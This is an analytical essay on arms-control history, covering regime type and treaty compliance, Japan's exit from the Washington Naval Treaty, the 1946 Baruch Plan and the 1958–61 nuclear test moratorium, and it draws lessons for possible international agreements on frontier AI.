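Thirteen of the 15 major US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties that Kreps and colleagues list eventually passed. Republican presidents signed nine of those and Democrats signed four. Democrats also signed the two that failed, SALT II and the comprehensive nuclear test ban, which the Senate rejected in 1999. With so few treaties, the difference between the parties is not statistically significant. The finding about side payments is more useful, because these payments can make a treaty's headline figures overstate how much a country is holding back.

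Presidents can also avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can easily drop it, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

### Changes of government

Elected governments have limited power to bind their successors. Carter, for example, discarded a nearly finished draft of SALT II that he inherited from the Nixon and Ford administrations. An autocrat who expects to rule for 20 years can in theory make a longer-lasting commitment, though nobody at home may be able to hold him to it.

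In *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Dothan, Kovac and Spruk argue that democracies give more weight to the long term than autocracies do. They argue that a government that respects its own constitution accepts sacrifices now for later benefits and will treat international promises the same way, whereas autocrats care mainly about keeping power. This is plausible for countries with strong courts, but it is hard to reconcile with how much an elected leader can gain from a popular decision just before a vote.

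A new government can begin restraint as well as end it. By one widely used set of dates, Argentina and Brazil both pursued nuclear weapons from 1978 and stopped in 1990, after elected civilians had replaced their military governments. Libya stopped without a change of government. Muammar Gaddafi gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after running it for three decades.

### A ruler's fear of losing control

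Autocrats are wary of powerful things they do not control, which might make them cautious about AI. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft of their 2014 article, reports that Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he restricted communication between his senior officers, and Iraqi commanders could hardly plan or train.

However, the same fear pushed rulers towards nuclear weapons. A strong army can overthrow its ruler, but a team of scientists is much less likely to, and the bomb they build may deter foreigners from trying. Way and Weeks think this is one reason personalist dictators wanted nuclear weapons so badly.

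AI could appeal to such a ruler for similar reasons, because it might do the work of soldiers and police who could refuse orders. But an AI system that nobody can control would be more dangerous to him than any general. His caution would depend on which of these he believed. Officials in a party regime have another reason to worry, since a security force of obedient machines would end their power to remove the leader. Legislators in a democracy have much the same reason to worry, and can express it more freely.

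### Who pursued nuclear weapons

Earlier studies that compared democracies with autocracies found little or no difference in whether they sought nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France, Israel and India were all democracies when they built the bomb, and they make up half of the ten countries that had built it by 2009. Nuclear weapons are also often popular with voters.

Way and Weeks argue that these studies missed a real effect because they treated all autocracies as alike. They used eight questions to score how personalist each regime was, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favour. Stalin and Mao count as personalist by this measure, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not. Way and Weeks then examined every country in each year from 1946 to 2009, using two different lists of nuclear programmes and dropping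 each country once it had the bomb. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years on one list and 5.4 per cent on the other, compared with 2.1 and 2.7 per cent for all other governments.

The gap remained after they allowed for the number of neighbouring countries, military and industrial resources, and income. In the most cautious version of the analysis, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing the bomb were about five times those of other governments on one list and six times on the other. If other governments had a 2 per cent chance of pursuing it in a given year, five times the odds would give a personalist regime a chance of about 9 per cent.

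Way and Weeks deliberately omitted some factors that earlier studies had included, such as how often a country got into military disputes, from their main models. Personalist rulers start more of these disputes, so adjusting for them would remove part of the effect that Way and Weeks wanted to measure. Adding the omitted factors made little difference to the results.

The figure of five or six times probably overstates how often dictators choose to start, because some were bad at building bombs and spent decades trying. When Way and Weeks counted only the decision to begin, personalist regimes were 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely to do so in a given year. This estimate rests on only 17 starts on one list and 15 on the other, and it is not statistically significant by the usual standard in several versions of the model. Historians also disagree about some of the cases. One list has Libya pursuing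 the bomb for 33 years, while the other omits it.

Non-personalist autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies. For this kind of restraint, at least, the important factor was how much power one person held. The study excludes governments once they have the dangerous technology, so it doesn't show which ones hold back after that. The United States and China have both already reached that stage with frontier AI.

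### Who keeps agreements

*Disaggregating Noncompliance* (Fuhrmann and Berejikian, 2012) examines whether countries with active nuclear weapons programmes between 1968 and 2004 joined the NPT and cheated, or stayed outside it. Governments whose leaders faced stronger constraints were less likely to join and cheat, but elections by themselves did not have this effect. This suggests that courts and legislatures, which can stop a leader between elections, matter more than elections do.

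It also shows why simply comparing compliance rates would be misleading. Suppose there are 100 democracies and 100 autocracies, and ten of each want the bomb. Eight of those ten democracies stay out of the treaty and two join and cheat, while two of the ten autocracies stay out and eight join and cheat. All the other countries join and comply. About 2 per cent of the democratic members then cheat, compared with 8 per cent of the autocratic ones, although equally many of each kind are trying to build a bomb. The democracies look almost four times as trustworthy because most of those that wanted a bomb stayed out of the treaty, as India and Israel did.

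This is a selection effect, which arises when the countries that sign a treaty differ from those that don't in ways that also affect how they behave. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the problem is hard to solve. Some countries joined the NPT because they had never wanted nuclear weapons, some wanted them but gave in to pressure, and some signed under one government and regretted it under the next. All of them have reason to say they never wanted the bomb, so outsiders can't reliably tell them apart.

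One remedy is to compare members with non-members that looked equally likely to join. According to CSIS, a 2016 study that did this estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. This is much better evidence than a raw comparison, but it can't adjust for intentions that governments hid. The same problem affects any claim that democracies keep their word more often.

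Larger studies avoid the shortage of cases by using votes at the United Nations, which do not measure a government's own restraint. Dothan and colleagues collected 188 General Assembly resolutions on violations of international law and counted each vote in favor as compliance, but a government can condemn another country's violation while committing its own. Their continuous score also multiplies each vote by how far the voter's institutions differ from the violator's, which builds part of the expected result into the measure.

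Tobias Risse studied UN votes on 1,178 resolutions from 1994 to 2016. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, he found that more democratic states gave more support to limits on conventional weapons. He found no overall difference on nuclear weapons, but democracies gave more support to nuclear proposals from other democracies than to those from autocracies. If they treat AI in the same way, Washington may resist a proposal from Beijing whatever its terms.

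### The Washington Naval Treaty

Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows what can happen inside a country when it decides to leave an agreement, which large studies like these can't show. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. At a conference in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many ships, build almost no new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, and keep to fixed totals.

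| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also barred new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer in its own waters. The five powers could not agree on a total for cruisers, so they limited only the size of each ship.

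Japan was partly democratic at the time. Political parties led most of its cabinets, but most adults could not vote, and the army and navy claimed to answer to the emperor alone. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led the delegation and accepted 60 per cent of the American total because he thought Japan could never win a building race against such a rich country. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji, wanted 70 per cent and was furious, but the minister overruled him.

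Over the next 12 years, Japan's civilians and moderate admirals lost the power to do that. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted new limits on cruisers and other smaller ships over the objections of the naval staff, who said he had usurped the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. Army officers seized Manchuria in 1931 without the cabinet's consent. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and Japan had no more party cabinets until after the Second World War. The navy then forced out senior officers who had supported the treaties.

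In 1934 Japan demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain, which refused. On 29 December it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Japan had the same constitution in 1934 as in 1922, but who could overrule whom had changed, and a simple label for its type of government would have missed that. Audience costs also worked against restraint, because the Japanese politicians who suffered were those who had kept the treaty's limits. The United States had four presidents between 1922 and 1934, and Britain changed its governing party several times, but neither left the treaty.

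Domestic politics was one cause, and Japan's expansion in China was another. The expansion made a war with the United States more likely, which might have made the ratio harder for any Japanese government to accept. But officers whom the cabinet could not restrain were partly responsible for the expansion, so the two explanations can't be separated using this case alone.

For the most part, Japan left the treaty openly instead of cheating. Some of its cruisers exceeded the limit, and it began designing the giant battleship *Yamato* in 1934, but it did not lay the ship down until November 1937, after the treaty had lapsed. Foreign navies could count Japan's battleships, though they badly underestimated the size of the *Yamato*.

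### What carries over to AI

The governments in these cases ordered the warships and the bombs. Private companies in both countries build the leading AI models, largely for paying customers, and did not need orders from a head of state to start. A ruler's personal ambitions therefore explain less about AI development than they did about the weapons programs in Libya or Iraq, and a government that wants restraint has to stop these companies.

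Courts and legislatures make it harder for an American president to break a promise quietly, but they also make promises harder to carry out. If a president imposed a pause that Congress had not authorised, a company could sue and might well win. China's leaders face far less risk of this. They told companies to pause their orders for H200 chips without having to defend the decision in court.

Informal verification should work fairly well for American companies as they are now. They employ thousands of people who talk to journalists, change employers and, in California, have legal protection if they report catastrophic risks. Outsiders can also learn a good deal from the models and papers that Chinese companies publish, but not about the work they keep secret. If either government moved the work into a secret project with vetted staff, outsiders would lose much of this information. A rival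 could then infer less from the country's form of government about whether it was cheating.

A treaty would still have to pass the Senate, and senators might ask for more spending on military AI in return. If the treaty did not cover military systems, the United States could end up slowing AI development at its companies while speeding it up in its armed forces. Companies and their investors could also try to undo a limit, as Japan's admirals did with naval limits, since they would lose the most from it and would have the money to fight it.

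A notice period in an AI agreement would protect the other side much less than it did in 1934. The battleship *Yamato* entered service seven years after Japan gave notice, so Japan's rivals had time to build ships of their own. A country leaving an AI agreement would already own its data centres and could begin a large training run the same day, unless the agreement had also put some of its chips out of use.

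## The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to give them up and put the industry that made them under an international authority, provided that every other country agreed never to build its own. The offer went further than Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies, which would keep its lead. The Soviet Union refused the offer and tested its own bomb in 1949.

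In November 1945, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy, because they saw no military defence against the bomb and expected other countries to learn to make it. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations (UN) commission, and the General Assembly created the 12-member commission in January 1946. The US government then had to decide what to propose.

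### Why inspection would not be enough

The State Department gave the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and the committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, began by rejecting the most obvious scheme, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. After seven weeks' work, the consultants had unanimously concluded that it would fail.

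The main trouble with inspection was that peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. A reactor that produces heat also produces plutonium, which can go into a bomb, so an inspector would have to find out what the owner meant to do with it. One estimate was that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to keep track of people as well as meters. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. Any government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme itself.

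The consultants proposed to transfer the dangerous work from nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. This was feasible because large-scale atomic energy needed uranium, and rich deposits occurred in only a few places. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". Inspectors would only have to find the mine, not prove what the ore was for.

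Countries and companies could still run research reactors and some power reactors under licence. The power reactors would use "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought nobody could turn into a bomb without a large technical effort. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode written with AI in mind, that such denaturing is not technically possible, so part of the boundary between safe and dangerous work was based on a mistake. The consultants did expect the boundary to move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

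The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, other countries would have similar ones on theirs. They estimated that the country would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972). During that year the other members could go to war with conventional weapons.

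### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing, in return for a written assurance that the United States would sign no treaty and disclose nothing without safeguards. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He made two important changes to the plan in his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

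The first was punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties for any country that broke the rules, and he wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto over those penalties. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed adding penalties, which they thought unworkable. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause pointless, because punishing a great power for building a bomb meant war, and the other powers could go to war without a Security Council vote.

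The clause still mattered to the Soviet Union, which could expect the other permanent members to outvote it. The United States had itself insisted on a veto when the UN was founded, because it would not let other countries order American forces into action.

Baruch's second change was to specify when the United States would stop making bombs, which the consultants had left open. The United States would stop production and dispose of its existing bombs only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

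### What Gromyko offered

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, destroy any they had within three months, and pass their own laws to punish violators. At the time, only the United States had any to destroy. A committee would work out how to check compliance, and the veto would remain.

The Soviet Union later accepted periodic inspections of declared sites but refused to host permanent inspectors. Its proposals contained almost nothing about finding undeclared sites. In July Truman had written to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the United States was sure that nobody else could arm.

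### The order of steps

When rivals make concessions in turn, the one that goes first is exposed if the other then stops. The consultants had wanted to leave stages out of the plan, because they feared that describing them would imply distrust and make the plan look like an American product. Acheson's committee insisted on including them. One of its members, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, argued that the United States had sent most of its army home while the Soviet Union had kept its own, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out in case somebody "doublecrossed" the Americans.

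The American proposals never set a detailed timetable. The table compares the order that Acheson's committee suggested (raw materials, then plants, then bombs) with Gromyko's.

| Stage | United States gives up | Soviet Union gives up | Risk to the United States if the Soviet Union stops here | Risk to the Soviet Union if the United States stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American plan: talks | Some secret theory | Nothing | A rival may get the bomb up to a year sooner | Lost time |
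| American plan: uranium and thorium | Control of its ore, and what it knows about finding more | Control of its ore, and secrecy about where it is | Small, because it still has its bombs and plants | An armed rival has learned where its uranium is |
| American plan: plants | Its sole possession of large plants, and the know-how to run them | The right to build its own plants | The Soviet Union could seize an Authority plant and have a bomb in about a year | It has no bomb programme, and the United States still has bombs |
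| American plan: bombs | Its bombs and their designs | Nothing further | It faces a larger army without the bomb | The United States may have hidden some bombs, or could rebuild them sooner |
| Soviet plan: ban | All its bombs, within three months | A promise not to build any | It has disarmed and cannot check on Soviet work | Small, because it had no bombs to destroy |
| Soviet plan: control | Secrecy about declared sites | The same | Secret work between visits or at undeclared sites | The same |

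Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of steps in the American plan as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn about Soviet uranium and then abandon the process with little loss. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection publicly in September 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

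This could stop the process before it began. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States values a world without atomic bombs at 3, and a world in which it keeps its bombs while the Soviet Union has opened its mines and given up its programme at 4. At the last stage, the United States does better by keeping its bombs. Soviet leaders can foresee this, so they refuse the first stage, even if they would prefer a world without bombs to an arms race. This is the commitment problem that Powell describes, because the United States would have to keep its promise just when it had least reason to do so.

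Smaller steps might have helped, such as the United States scrapping a few bombs for each Soviet region that the Authority surveyed. But the United States would still have known how to build more bombs, while the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its uranium secret again.

### The vote and the Soviet test

On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a press account in which Gromyko repeats his demand for an early ban, while the approved report required any ban to be part of a single comprehensive treaty. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention was enough to block it. The plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department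 history. The commission kept meeting but reported an impasse in May 1948, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949.

By then the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, in August 1949. Most American intelligence officers and military planners had not expected it so soon. The year before, Groves had likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The American arsenal had meanwhile grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100.

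### Whether either government meant to agree

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway and published by the Wilson Center, examines cables from Stalin's files. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

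Holloway does not think this shows that either man wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, also think the Soviet offer was mainly propaganda, and perhaps a way to learn about the American programme.

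The cables are better evidence of Soviet bad faith than the crash programme, because a government that hoped for a treaty but doubted it would get one would also have kept working on a bomb. The United States went on making bombs throughout the talks. In the cables, Molotov asked for the inspection bodies because the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for lacking any provision for control, and he placed them within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

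Historians disagree more about whether the Americans were sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on Gregg Herken and Barton Bernstein, find every sign that the consultants believed in their plan. Baruch's motives are less clear, but may have included vanity and a wish to limit the danger to the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. Shane Maddock argues instead that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. Truman's advisers were also divided. Groves would have given up the bomb only after war itself had been outlawed and the ban could be enforced, and many officials felt no urgency because they expected the American monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for show.

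The most plausible reading is that the consultants were sincere, that Truman would have accepted control only on terms that left most of the risk with Moscow, and that Stalin would have refused any plan that stopped him from building a bomb. The claim about Stalin is the hardest to prove because nobody offered him a plan with its steps in a better order, though a better order might not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been sufficient. One was the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

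The form of government explains less. Stalin could decide alone, while Truman had to satisfy Congress, but American commitments were not especially dependable even towards a fellow democracy. Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill that their countries would continue to collaborate fully on atomic energy after the war. In April 1946 Truman decided that the promise covered only basic science. In August he signed a law that ruled out the wider help Britain had expected, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

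### How writers on AI use the plan

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning, though some value the plan for widening the range of ideas that governments will consider. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the consultants' concept of international control for AI in 2024. The review also cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This objection applies more strongly to Amodei's coalition than to the 1946 plan, which at least promised to end the American lead eventually.

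Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, draws the lessons that agreements are hard, "especially with dictatorships", and that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single world monopoly. The second lesson has better support than the first, because a democratic rival would also have hesitated to reveal its uranium to a country that kept its bombs. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, which the American and Soviet governments shared in 1946.

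The closest parallel to uranium in AI is the advanced chip. Few companies can make these chips, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. If an international authority owned every large data centre, inspectors could treat any other large data centre as a warning sign without knowing what it was training. The parallel is weaker for AI that already exists. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, and that AI weapons will probably be neither. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them, which nobody can do with plutonium.

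International ownership would be much harder to arrange for AI now. In 1946 governments ran the few atomic plants, and commercial nuclear power was years away. An AI authority would have to take over a large private industry with more than a billion users. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

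The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, whereas the American lead in AI is a matter of months. The United States and its rival therefore both have frontier or near-frontier systems to restrict, and they could make similar concessions at the same time, which was impossible when only one side had bombs. But because the gap is so small, a few months of undetected cheating could put the follower ahead.

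Truman and Stalin each feared the bomb mainly in the other's hands. An AI system that escaped human control would also threaten its makers, which could favour agreement. But governments may be harder to persuade of that danger than they were of the bomb's in 1946, when everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

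## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 and the partial test ban

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing them without a treaty or inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years and ended when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret. Two years later, the same three governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

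A test ban would restrict countries much less than the 1946 plan. Each country could keep its weapons and make more, but would find it harder to develop new designs. Public pressure for a ban came mainly from fear of fallout. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, almost twice as powerful as its designers expected, spread radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

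### A pause without a treaty

On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a long series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. The Americans went ahead with a series planned for that summer. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then said that Western tests had released his government from its promise. In *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*, Cumming told the US secretary of state that Moscow was exploiting a normal gap between its tests.

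Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed on the outline of a monitoring system. The next day President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did not resume its own. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* (1958) made any extension conditional on a working inspection system and progress towards wider arms control.

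All three countries hurried to test in September and October, and the Soviet Union continued into November. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the November tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing as well.

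The Soviet Union pledged in August 1959 not to test unless "the Western Powers" did, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. Britain said it would not test while the Geneva talks remained useful. The United States let its commitment expire at the end of December. Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the country was now free to resume testing but would announce any tests in advance.

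France had joined neither the talks nor the pause and exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. Three more French tests followed by April 1961. The United States and Britain still refrained from testing, but France was their ally, and the Soviet Union had not specified in its pledge whether France counted as a Western power. Moscow later cited the French tests as one of its reasons for resuming.

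### What seismic stations could tell apart

A test in the air produces sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, all of which instruments can pick up from far away. Sound from an underwater test carries across oceans. A test deep underground may leave only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. In 1958 the American network around the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more with 90 to 100 per cent certainty, but could not identify them as explosions, according to Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

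The Geneva scientists relied on first motion, the direction in which the ground first moves, to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. A clear downward first movement at even one station therefore points to an earthquake. With small events, however, background vibration can hide the first movement. The Western scientists also warned that a country running its own stations could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

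*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) gives the estimates from the Geneva conference. Western scientists thought existing stations could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 20 kilotons or more, but only 5 per cent of those equivalent to one kiloton or more. Identifying 90 per cent at one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a network of about 170, which could identify 90 per cent at five kilotons. That would leave 20 events a year to inspect by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one. There was very little evidence for these figures, because the scientists had data from only one contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada.

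In January 1959 the Americans announced that further tests in Nevada had shown that detecting tests was much harder than they had thought. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion and refused to reopen the technical questions. Its doubts about the numbers were justified. US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that the error took several years to come to light. Meanwhile, Eisenhower's science adviser used the same figures to tell him that unless inspectors checked about 1,715 events a year, they would have almost no chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons.

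Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, also worked out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. In theory, a 100-kiloton test might then look like a half-kiloton one. Even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, or a cube 100 metres on each side, and several officials doubted that anyone could dig it.

In February 1960 the United States proposed to permit underground tests below about 20 kilotons and ban all others. The Soviet Union accepted this on condition that the smaller tests also stopped while scientists studied how to detect them. The leaders were to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

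### The Soviet tests of 1961

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin, that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. The series lasted about two months. American officials put the total at "almost fifty" tests, according to a meeting record in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The largest had a yield of 50 megatons or more, over 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

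At the same meeting in November, the intelligence official Herbert Scoville estimated that Soviet practical preparations had begun that spring and the main build-up in the Arctic in July, while design work had continued since 1958. The Soviets broke no promise by continuing design work, and Eisenhower had said openly that American laboratories would continue theirs. The build-up at the test site is better evidence of deception, because Soviet diplomats were still negotiating a ban in Geneva. Its timing suggests that the deception lasted several months, rather than that Moscow had planned it since the pause began.

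President John F. Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan responded on 3 September by offering to ban tests in the atmosphere without inspections. After the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests. The first, on 15 September, had a force of only 2.6 kilotons. Tests in the atmosphere took much longer to prepare and began in the Pacific in April 1962. By then Kennedy had promised in a televised address "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

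### How many inspections

Negotiators kept trying for a complete ban. The table shows how many inspections a year each side would accept on Soviet territory. The figures come mostly from Burr and Montford, but the American figure of seven comes from The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
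| August 1962 | Number left open | None |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, then 7 | 2 or 3 |

The number of inspections the United States demanded fell partly because the science improved. In July 1962 researchers in a US programme called Vela reported that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than the Americans had assumed. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Wiesner told Kennedy that about 75 Soviet seismic events a year above two kilotons would remain unidentified, and that 100 unmanned stations inside the country might cut this to 20. He thought ten or fewer inspections would be enough, but could not imagine that fewer than three would be reasonable.

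A simple calculation shows how much the stations could have helped. Suppose a country hides six tests among 75 unidentified events, inspectors choose events at random, and they always recognise a test when they visit one. The chance that three inspections all miss is

(69/75) × (68/74) × (67/73) = 0.78

so three inspections have a 22 per cent chance of catching the cheat. Ten have a 59 per cent chance. If the tests were among only 20 unidentified events, three inspections would have a 68 per cent chance, which is better than ten could do without the extra stations. Real inspectors would have used intelligence to choose where to go, which would have raised these odds. But they might also have searched hundreds of square kilometres without finding proof.

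Kennedy privately authorised a settlement at five inspections. Khrushchev, who believed that an American negotiator had already offered him two to four, refused to accept more than three. The negotiator denied having made the offer.

Seismology can't explain why the two sides failed to close a gap of two inspections. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Khrushchev's suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union. On the American side, conservative senators wanted a system that nobody could cheat. Burr and Montford doubt that agreement on the number of inspections would have been enough.

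### The treaty of August 1963

A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors. Eisenhower proposed a version of this in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan repeated the idea in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev turned it down each time. He accepted it in July 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech in June. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was about to test its own bomb, and a treaty would help to isolate it.

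The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests may continue if they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Each party monitors the others with its own instruments and may withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

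The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had first made their support conditional on an energetic underground test programme, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of other countries. Kreps and colleagues found similar side payments in later arms treaties.

### Testing underground

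American officials had expected underground testing to be slow and limited. In November 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that deep, wide holes were hard to drill, so it was doubtful that vertical shafts could take tests much above 20 kilotons. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote in the margin, "Of course it can be done." By 1971 the United States had exploded a bomb of about five megatons at the bottom of a shaft in Alaska.

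Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the three decades after the early talks, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that the partial test ban did not constrain weapons development, at least by the superpowers. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China, the two countries that most wanted to test, refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until the mid-1970s and China until 1980.

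The treaty's clearest success was in public health, because American, British and Soviet tests no longer put fallout into the air. A 2001 US government study tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

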